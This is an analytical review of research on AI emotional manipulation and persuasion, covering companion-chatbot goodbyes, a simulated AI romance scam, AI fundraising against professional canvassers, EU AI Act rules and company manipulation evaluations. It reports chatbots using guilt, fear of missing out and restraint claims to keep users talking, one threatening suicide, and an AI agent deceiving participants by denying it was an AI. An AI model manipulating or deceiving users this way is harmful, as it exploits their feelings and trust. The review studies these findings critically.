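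After the chat, participants rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt when the chatbot replied to their goodbye. The researchers tested which of these feelings statistically accounted for the longer conversations. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the tactic that used fear of missing out. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, so angry people seem to have replied angrily and then left.

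Guilt explained none of the effects, although some of the chatbot's replies seemed designed to produce it. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because people feel guilty mainly towards those they are close to, and these participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The study also found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

Curiosity explains less of the effect than the headline suggests. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the researchers compared only a reply that played on fear of missing out with a neutral goodbye. Curiosity was higher after the manipulative reply, at about 68 out of 100 compared with 51. But it statistically accounted for only six or seven seconds of extra conversation, while the same tactic had added 82 seconds in the previous experiment. People also rated their curiosity after deciding whether to stay, so some may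 have inferred it from that decision.

Politeness, which was not one of the four feelings, may account for part of the rest. About 43% of the people who wrote back replied politely. Some comforted the chatbot or offered to return later, even after it had claimed to be physically restraining them. They seem to have been following the usual rule that it is rude to walk away from someone who is still talking, and a chatbot can use that habit without changing anyone's mood.

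The third experiment also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. Five minutes and fifteen minutes gave the same result, so fear of missing out seems to work without a relationship, though fifteen minutes is too short to form much of one. The experiment did not test guilt, so it is poor evidence about whether guilt works the same way.

### Noticing and staying anyway

In a fourth experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Physical restraint and emotional neglect provoked the strongest backlash. People rated their intention to stop using the imaginary company's app at 74 and 70 out of 100 after these two tactics, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. The rating was 43 after fear of missing out, so the tactic that worked best did not increase people's intention to quit.

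De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because people rated all five replies, including the one that used fear of missing out, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed something but not minded it enough to leave the app.

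Noticing the manipulation may still offer some protection. In the summary of a 2026 talk on the same research, De Freitas reports that people who saw manipulative intent behind the reply were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

The participants in these experiments had no history with the chatbot, whereas many users of companion apps have had the same companion for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

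A sample of 16, recruited online, can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that the tactics in the audit also occur in long relationships. Guilt might have an effect there that it lacked in the laboratory, because someone who has looked after a companion for a year has far more reason to feel responsible for it.

### Trust first, then the request

Romance scammers deliberately use attachment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. The workers find lonely or trusting people with money, spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, and then pass the victims to senior staff, who persuade them to make fake investments. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only found victims and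 talked to them.

Most of the work is therefore ordinary, friendly conversation, and the researchers tested whether an AI could do it. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two people for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. Both followed a similar plan of emotional support and gradual self-disclosure, and all conversations were platonic.

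The agent tried to pass as human by waiting before answering, making small typing errors, keeping a summary of each day's conversation and sometimes getting in touch first. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated. The remaining 22 came from 12 countries, and most had university degrees.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI's request succeeded with 46% of participants and the human's with 18%. Participants also filled in three standard questionnaires about trust and connection. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the combined score averaged 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. That difference was significant (p = 0.007) and clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on how reliable it seemed, but that difference was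 not significant.

The result for the apps is much less secure. Of the 22 people, ten (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Since everyone received both requests, the relevant test compares the number who agreed only to the AI's request with the number who agreed only to the human's. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, those numbers are six and zero, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.03). If even one of the four refused the AI's request, the difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

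The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked participants to try a productivity app it said it had written. The researchers varied the request so that participants wouldn't become suspicious after hearing the same one twice. But trying an app a friend has made is a favour, and people may agree to that more readily than to downloading a game, however much they trust the person asking.

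The AI may also have won trust simply by being available. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". The human partners did the job as part of their regular duties and presumably had less time and patience. They also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week and then use it to get a small favour, but weak evidence that the AI was better than a skilled human at turning affection into compliance. Its results can't be used to predict how many people would hand over their savings.

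Only one participant concluded without help that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts and asked, but the agent denied it, and nearly all of them believed the denial. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Picking the AI out of two partners may also be much easier than suspecting one unprompted, because participants who thought both were human had no reason to compare them.

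Later models are not always more honest about being an AI. Greenberg reports that in a newer test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI when instructed to pose as a human. Claude Opus 5 admitted it when told that such deception was unethical, but not when asked only whether it was a bot. Anthropic replied that the original study used a model no longer available, and that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the company's own simulated romance scams.

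### Does attachment make people say yes?

The scam experiment had no partner who made the same request without a week of friendship first. Since some people install an app when a stranger asks them politely, the experiment can't show how much the friendship contributed.

A much larger experiment measured how attachment develops, but it did not end with a request. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model sought a relationship, for example by joking, talking about its feelings and showing interest in the user. They did this with a *steering vector*, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

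People who talked to a relationship-seeking model rated their sadness when conversations ended about 6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who talked to a distant one. They also felt better understood (by about 10 points) and relied on the model slightly more (by 2.7 points). Reliance included acting on the model's advice, so it is the closest of these measures to complying with a request.

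These people became more attached to the model while enjoying it less. In the first session they found it 11 points more engaging than the distant version, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. A moderately friendly model produced more attachment than a very friendly one. The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner. People who discussed personal matters relied on it 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, and that gap grew over the month.

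Kirk and colleagues provide good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people somewhat attached to it. The average increase in sadness at parting was modest, at 6 points, and nobody has shown whether such attachment makes people more likely to give money when the chatbot asks. A cautious guess is that it would make most people slightly more likely to give and a few people much more likely, as with romance scams.

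Experiments in which a chatbot makes a request without first building a long relationship with the person have had mixed results. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in whether they sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. These combinations made no significant difference to donations.

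People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, cared less about the cause and trusted the chatbot less, yet they tended to donate more. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It resembles Small and Verrochi's result with the photograph of a sad child, in that an appeal that made people feel worse may have led them to give more.

Across all the chatbots, people who trusted the chatbot more also donated more. But the pessimistic chatbots lowered trust without lowering donations. Generous people may be more trusting, in which case making people trust a chatbot more would not raise donations. A correlation between closeness and giving is therefore not evidence that a company can raise donations by making people feel closer to its chatbot.

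Friendliness can also put people off. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports that small talk by an AI customer service representative backfired. In its experiments, people imagined asking for help with, for example, an online order, and some of the representatives first chatted about the flu season. The same behaviour works better in companion apps, perhaps because their users want a friend, while customers asking about an order probably don't.

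### Where the feeling came from and who wanted it

| | Biased adviser | Companion's goodbye | Simulated romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which imaginary option to prefer | Whether to keep talking | Whether to install an app |
| Feeling | Pleasure and reassurance, not measured | Curiosity and anger | Trust and closeness |
| Source of the feeling | Talk about the options | The reply to the goodbye | A week of friendly texting |
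| Who set the aim | Researchers | Researchers, using replies from real apps | Researchers, copying scammers |
| Who noticed | 8% to 29% mentioned a hidden motive | People rated the replies as manipulative | One of 22 identified the AI unaided |

None of these experiments tested a strictly incidental emotion. The companion's reply made people curious or angry about their decision whether to leave, so those feelings were integral. The biased adviser's praise and reassurance were also mostly about the options, although some of its charm may have made people feel good for reasons unrelated to the fitness trackers.

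Trust in a friend is harder to classify. It resembles an incidental emotion because it grew out of conversations that had nothing to do with the app. But a friend's recommendation is normally a good reason to try something, and here the reason was false because the friend did not exist. The scam is therefore more a case of deception than of priming. If the participants had known the truth about their partner, they could have judged the request well.

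This research therefore hasn't tested an AI assistant that shows someone a sad film and then asks for money for an unrelated hospital. The evidence is better for an assistant that works on people's feelings about the request itself or about the assistant.

Researchers chose the chatbot's goal in all three experiments, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for the commercial companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the manipulative goodbyes came from developers' instructions, training that rewarded longer conversations, or patterns the models learned by accident. On three of the apps, the audit used popular characters, whose personalities may also have affected the replies. The audit found no manipulative goodbyes on Flourish, which shows that a companion app can do without them but does not explain why the other apps produced them.

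Training could create such an aim without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's immediate reactions to short conversations, and participants in their study liked relationship-seeking models most at the beginning. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 from 1 to 10 on how much the models sought a relationship, and the average rose by almost one point a year.

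## An AI fundraiser against professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, compared an AI model with professional fundraisers. They released their results in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and revised them in November as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Three of their four experiments were about political opinions. The fourth asked people for donations, which neither the romance scam experiment nor Kirk's four-week study of attachment did. It resembles the case of an assistant that asks for £10 for a children's hospital, except that this assistant didn't show anyone a film and was instructed to argue from facts.

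### The contest

The researchers recruited 2,888 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Software randomly assigned each person a partner for a text conversation. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject unrelated to the charity. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The fundraising conversations typically lasted ten minutes and five turns, and participants could leave after the second turn.

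Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest. The researchers chose that charity because the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, knew it well. Its team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Claude had an advantage in preparation, though. The researchers picked it because it had persuaded people best in their earlier experiments, and they gave it a strategy that had worked in a large experiment on petitions, while the canvassers relied on their own experience. The comparison therefore can't show how the canvassers would have done with the same strategy.

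### Three times what?

The effects below are in percentage points, or pence per person.

| Version | AI, compared with control | Canvassers, compared with control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | +17.2 | +6.4 | 10.8 |
| November 2026 | +21.3 | +6.6 | 14.7 |

The June version described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version puts the figure at more than three times. Both ratios compare the *increase* over the control group, whose members could also give. If the control group gave 30 pence on average, the revised figures would mean that people gave about 51 pence after talking to the AI and 37 pence after talking to a canvasser, so the AI would have raised about 1.4 times as much money.

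The ratio is also less certain than the gap, because its denominator, the canvassers' effect, is small. "Ten to fifteen pence more per person" is therefore a safer summary than any multiple. In June, the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. With a gap of 14.7, the AI would be about six times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were 3 points, and just over twice as effective if it were 12. The June interval for the gap ran from 6.4 to 15.1, which excludes zero and just includes the revised estimate.

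In the June analysis, the share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra donors per hundred people could explain at most 6 pence of the 10.8-pence gap in donations per person. Larger gifts must explain the rest, and probably most of the gap, since donors rarely all give the maximum. In Small and Verrochi's experiment, by contrast, a photograph of a sad child produced many more donors but no significant increase in how much each donor gave.

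If gifts have a standard deviation of 40 pence, as in earlier examples, the AI's effect of 21.3 pence is a d of about 0.53. That is twice the average effect in Fan and Cheng's synthesis of research on sadness and helping, and about the same as the effect of that one photograph. The test of the photograph was arguably harder, because everyone in that experiment received a flier for the charity and only the child's expression varied, whereas the control group here had a conversation about something else. Some of the AI's effect must come from making any case for Save the Children at all. The canvassers also made a case, so the gap between them and the AI is a better measure of skill.

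### What the AI was told and what people noticed

The one strategy in Claude's instructions was to share concrete facts about how an individual donation produces measurable results for the charity, which the researchers call *impact-efficacy* information. Claude was not instructed to put anyone in a mood, arouse pity or make people feel guilty.

Participants nonetheless rated the AI higher than the canvassers on emotional activation. They answered 14 questions about their partner, two for each of seven possible ways of getting someone to donate, and the AI scored higher on all 14. The largest differences were for helping people form a concrete plan to act (15.0 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (12.6 points), neither of which was in the AI's instructions. The third largest was for providing impact information (10.3 points), which was in the instructions. The difference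 for emotional activation was smaller.

Someone who has enjoyed a conversation may rate everything about it more highly, so these ratings don't prove that the AI secretly worked on people's feelings. Participants also found the AI more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better at making arguments. People who intend to give may also conclude that something must have moved them. If the ratings tracked the instructions closely, impact information should have shown the biggest difference, and it didn't.

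The model may really have used all seven strategies, since nothing stopped it. Facts about what a pound does for a hungry child can also cause pity, an integral emotion that could be part of why those facts persuade people. The ratings can't separate these possibilities because every participant who talked to Claude got the same instructions. To find out whether emotion mattered, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some people to an AI that appealed to emotion and others to one that didn't.

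### More claims in less time

The experiments on political opinions offer a better clue to why the AI did well. People rated their agreement with a policy, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The AI's opponents included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and it shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. So the researchers tested a slowed-down AI, which had to wait as long as a debater and write replies of about the same length. By then, 43 of the debaters had returned after about eight hours of practice with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The slowed-down AI tied with them (a difference of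 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. It lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it by 6 or 7 points. Across the types of human and AI persuader, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

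Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI wins by giving more information. This is probably right for political opinions, but the restriction cut four-fifths of the AI's words, so it lost most of its room for stories, compliments and sympathy as well as facts. The 89% comes from comparing a small number of group averages, and a persuader who makes more claims also writes more of everything else. A cleaner test would hold length constant and vary only the number of facts.

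According to the revised version, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less. This complicates the line between persuasion and manipulation, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws at deception. A person who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can in principle check each one, but is unlikely to. An AI that argued only from false facts would manipulate people while appearing to persuade them, without stirring any emotion.

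Nobody has tested the slowed-down AI as a fundraiser, so we don't know whether the AI's lead over the canvassers would also disappear. Information might matter less in fundraising, because the same researchers had already found that what changes people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do.

### Information against emotion

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. After talking to an AI, participants could sign by entering their name and email address, which went to the organisation behind the petition. In the first of two experiments, with 8,000 people in the UK, they could also donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4.

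The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, including a 19.7 percentage point rise in the share of people who signed. But conversations that changed opinions more were not better at getting people to act, and there was no sign that information drove action as it did opinion. Someone who already agrees that pigs deserve better may still not bother to sign. More facts about pigs won't do much to change that, but a nudge to sign now might.

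The second experiment randomly assigned 9,950 people to one of eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each, or to a control group of 2,000. The donation study lacked this random assignment. In one strategy, the AI had instructions to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid images, the viewpoint of those affected and talk of injustice. In another it was to give facts and expert findings about the issue, and in a third it was to show what an individual action achieves. The rest used plans, commitments, regret, the participant's self-image, or whatever mixture the AI chose.

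The AI that used facts about the issue raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of any version. The AI that could mix strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. The emotional version raised it by at most 20.6 points, so it beat the factual one by no more than 4.4. With about 1,000 people per group, chance alone can produce a difference of roughly that size. The experiment therefore suggests that emotion may have a small advantage over facts about the issue, but it gives little support to the idea that emotion is the key to getting people to act.

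Hackenburg and colleagues introduced the donation study by saying this earlier work showed that conversations full of information are less effective at moving people to political action. This slightly overstates the results, because the differences between strategies were small and the factual approach clearly worked. But the petition study does explain their choice of instructions for Claude. Facts about an issue differ from facts about what an action achieves. A person who learns that millions of children are hungry can still feel that giving a pound is pointless, and learning what the pound buys answers that objection.

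The emotional strategy also tried to stir feelings about the subject of the petition. Outrage about the treatment of asylum seekers is a reason, good or bad, to sign a petition on their behalf. None of the eight versions tried to use something unrelated to put people in a mood before asking for a signature, so the comparison does not test incidental emotion. The influence of incidental emotion on giving is uncertain even in experiments designed to find it.

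Signing a petition is also free. Emotion could matter more, or less, when people are asked for money, and other evidence on that is mixed. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* describes an experiment in which 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which is known for doing a lot of good per dollar. Many researchers think that people choose charities by feeling and so ignore evidence about how much good a charity does. An AI that made the case for the foundation in conversation raised donations to it by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a single written message from an AI raised them by 28.7%. Evidence can apparently shift donations away from a favourite charity. But the experiment didn't test an emotional appeal for comparison, and because participants had to give away the whole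 dollar, it mostly measured how they divided it between the charities.

### When guilt goes with refusal

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang et al., 2019) paired up online workers and had one try to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used AI models to sort the persuaders' 10,600 messages from these 1,017 conversations into 41 strategies. When the persuader tried to make the other person feel guilty, 33% of conversations ended in a donation, compared with 56% of the others. When the persuader offered something in return, such as matching the donation, 72% ended in a donation, compared with 52% of the others.

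These are correlations, and the obvious alternative explanation is that persuaders use guilt, such as by mentioning dying children, when a partner seems reluctant to give. Petrova and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for how positive and interested the partner sounded, and guilt was still associated with lower odds of giving. But they measured the partner's tone over the whole conversation, including the replies to the guilt, so the adjustment can't establish whether the guilt or the reluctance came first. The three AI models they used to detect guilt also gave inconsistent results. One flagged 104 conversations, but all three flagged only 16 in common.

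A more secure result is that the choice of strategy predicted little. Petrova and colleagues also grouped the strategies into broad categories, and the nine that appeared in at least 20 conversations together explained around 1.5% of the variation in whether people gave. That agrees with the petition experiment, where eight quite different instructions to an AI had fairly similar effects. The choice between emotional and rational appeals doesn't seem to be the main reason some persuaders do better than others.

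### A pound, a keyboard and a paid participant

Prolific participants in the donation study earned about £12 an hour, so the £1 bonus was worth five minutes of their time, and they had only just received it. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36.50 each, from their own pockets. The AI's effect of 21 pence on a £1 bonus may not scale up to an extra £7.70 from a person with £36.50 in hand, because people may think harder, or refuse, when they would miss the money. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the decision as low-stakes and say the results may differ for large or regular donations.

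The text format probably handicapped the canvassers. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a canvasser on a doorstep could have said well over 200 words in the 95 seconds a debater needed to type 54. That is close to the length of the AI's replies. If the AI leads because it can say more, its lead is biggest in text, where people are slowest. An AI that talked aloud would have to slow down to a speed its listener could follow. Canvassers also can't use their faces or voices in a text chat, though in other experiments cited in the study, video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

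Participants may also have given more because they did not know they were talking to a machine. In a fundraising experiment by Niu, Wang and colleagues (*AI helps until you say it does*), letters written by people and by AI raised donations by similar amounts, but the gain disappeared when readers learned that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited the text. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may judge a policy argument on its merits and still resent a machine that asks them for money. Wording may matter too. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment with 345 participants in which an openly artificial fundraiser drew 70 out of 100 imaginary tokens with a first-person story and 45 with a third-person one.

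About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new decision about donating and detected no effect of the earlier conversation. The lack of a lasting effect matters more to a charity that hopes for regular donors than to one that already has the money, because an AI would apparently have to ask again for each gift. It also suggests that the AI had not changed how people felt about giving in general, or put them off it. The effect of the hidden argument for social media faded similarly in the pilot of the eight-week chatbot experiment.

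An AI fundraiser would also have to get people to listen. Participants in the donation study spent ten minutes with a fundraiser because they were paid to. Most people are not that patient with a charity's chatbot, and the assistant in the eight-week experiment rarely got a chance to bring up its subject. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and finds no evidence that this has happened. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also says that the advantage over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab.

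Their argument is good evidence against large effects on the public so far, but it doesn't show that AI is unable to produce them. An organisation that raised 10% more with a chatbot would have no reason to announce it, and outsiders wouldn't notice. Finding an audience is also easier for an assistant that people already talk to every day than for one that a charity has to advertise. Such an assistant could make its case during a conversation the user started, though a user who came for help with a recipe might give it far less than ten minutes.

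## Laws, company policies and personal defences against AI manipulation

Suppose an AI assistant that a woman talks to every day waits until it can tell from her messages that she is sad, then asks her to give to a children's hospital without mentioning what it noticed. In the European Union, the rules that best fit this case are in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, Article 5 has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans, 5(1)(a) and 5(1)(b), concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

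The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the law means. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

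### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
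4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, influence people without their awareness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. One of the Commission's examples is very close to emotional priming. In it, a system plays background sounds or shows images to alter people's mood, such as by making them anxious.

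The Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament. The change matters here because most emotional primes aren't subliminal. People know they are watching a film about a dead dog, for example, even if they don't notice how it affects what they do next.

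The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated its responses more highly during training when it used them. It therefore matters less legally whether the makers of companion apps intended their chatbots to try to stop users from leaving when they say goodbye. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

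A material distortion is a substantial effect on behaviour. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but when a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they can consider that person instead. The Commission also sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, which includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and few people who use an assistant could claim to understand that.

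Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, duration and reversibility matter, as does the person's vulnerability.

Article 5(1)(b) protects particular groups, whatever technique the system uses. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are likely to. There is no need to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. (Bundesnetzagentur lists the same four conditions for both bans, apparently by mistake, since the text of 5(1)(b) mentions no techniques.)

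Sadness alone does not bring anyone under 5(1)(b). The Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anybody can experience them, though exploiting them may still violate 5(1)(a). Being deep in debt or temporarily out of work can bring someone under 5(1)(b). A sad, solvent woman of 35 would therefore have to rely on 5(1)(a), while a woman of 80 with a failing memory might be protected by both.

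### One request, with the facts changed

Suppose the user lives in an EU country. The Commission describes a similar case, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, so secretly waiting until the user is sad would probably count as a manipulative technique. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the facts.

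| Request | Does the ban apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| £5, with hidden timing | Almost certainly not | Losing £5 is not significant harm |
| £5 a week for ten years, with hidden timing | Unclear | The total is £2,600, which some people could afford and others could not |
| Life savings, with hidden timing | Possibly | The harm is severe, but the timing must have had a substantial effect |
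| Life savings, with aim and timing disclosed | Probably not | She can take the influence into account, unless she cannot resist it |
| Life savings of someone with a failing memory, which the system exploits | Probably, under 5(1)(b) | Age or disability makes her vulnerable, and the harm is severe |

The £5 case shows that Article 5 does not ban all manipulation. Even if the assistant manipulated the user as the Commission defines the term, the ban would not apply.

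When someone gives away their life savings, the harm is obvious but the distortion is harder to establish. Sadness has a small average effect on giving, and very few people would give away everything they own because of a passing mood. If someone did, the assistant had probably done more than time its request. It might have spent weeks building the person's trust, or invented an emergency. The ban therefore fits an automated romance scam much better than it fits emotional timing alone.

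How much disclosure helps the company depends on what it discloses. Saying "I'm raising money for a children's hospital" reveals the aim but not the reason for asking now. Saying "You seem sad, and I'm asking now because you may give more" reveals both, though few fundraisers would want to say it. The Commission treats openness as a mark of lawful persuasion, but it also says Article 5(1)(a) can cover people who know about an attempt to influence them and still cannot resist it.

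The Commission accepts some influence for a good purpose, such as a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. That example would offer the company little support if it argued that the money went to sick children. The smokers themselves benefit, and their discomfort is temporary, but a donor who has lost her savings gets nothing comparable in return.

### The problem of proof

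One objection to the ban is that nobody can prove a small effect on one person. Suppose half of all users would give if the assistant asked at a neutral moment, and that asking when they are sad raises their inclination to give by 0.2 standard deviations. About 58 in 100 would then give. If the timing put nobody off, eight of those 58 would give only because they were asked when sad. The chance that the timing changed a particular donor's decision is therefore about 14%, so an authority that had to prove it did would nearly always fail.

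The Commission's guidelines partly answer this objection. Authorities do not have to show that the distortion or the harm has already happened, only that the technique is capable of causing it and likely to do so. They can draw on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life. If a company had tested different moments on randomly chosen users to find out when they gave most, the results would be strong evidence against it.

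The likely effects still have to be substantial. An increase from 50 to 58 donors in 100 is easy to prove with enough users, but however strong the proof, it might not be a material distortion of anyone's behaviour.

The guidelines give less support to the idea that many small harms add up to a significant one. The Commission says that psychological harm can accumulate over time, and it counts cumulative effects and the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant. But it also says that the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A scheme that took £1 from each of 100 million people would therefore probably escape the ban. The ban would be more likely to cover repeated requests that slowly emptied one person's account. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's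 freedoms and carry the highest fines.

Other EU laws may cover smaller cases. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm, so it could cover an assistant that exploits sadness to sell a £5 product. It is less clear whether it covers charity appeals, because it governs how businesses treat consumers. Data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly and openly, so if an assistant secretly records a user's moods and then asks for a small gift, the record may be easier to challenge than the request. Article 5 separately bans AI that infers emotions, but only in workplaces and educational institutions.

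### What AI companies look for

Companies' own rules could cover manipulation that the law does not. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level before the public can use it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

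One user's loss would fall far below that threshold, even if she gave away her life savings. A model that could empty thousands of people's savings accounts might reach it. The threshold also concerns what a model can do, so it would not stop someone from using a less capable model to exploit sad people.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold. It recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read cards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers then measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than the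 earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that it was well short of the threshold. Its account of the test doesn't give a figure for the result that would have raised an alert, so that conclusion is hard for outsiders to check.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and food supplements. About a third of participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest talked to the model when it had the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

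In the policy experiments, participants could give up part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) for a civic organisation that, unknown to them, did not exist. The model was better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to say they would sign a petition, but donations did not differ significantly. This is consistent with the large effect of Claude's fundraising for Save the Children, because the control group in that study talked about something unrelated, whereas the control group here read arguments for the same side. In the investment experiments, the model did make people more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy.

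In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was explicitly instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Similarly, the biased shopping adviser did no more harm when it had a list of tactics.

Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in what people believed and did. This correlation is only exploratory, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, as human fundraisers probably do. Still, it doesn't support the idea that chatbots persuade best by making people feel bad.

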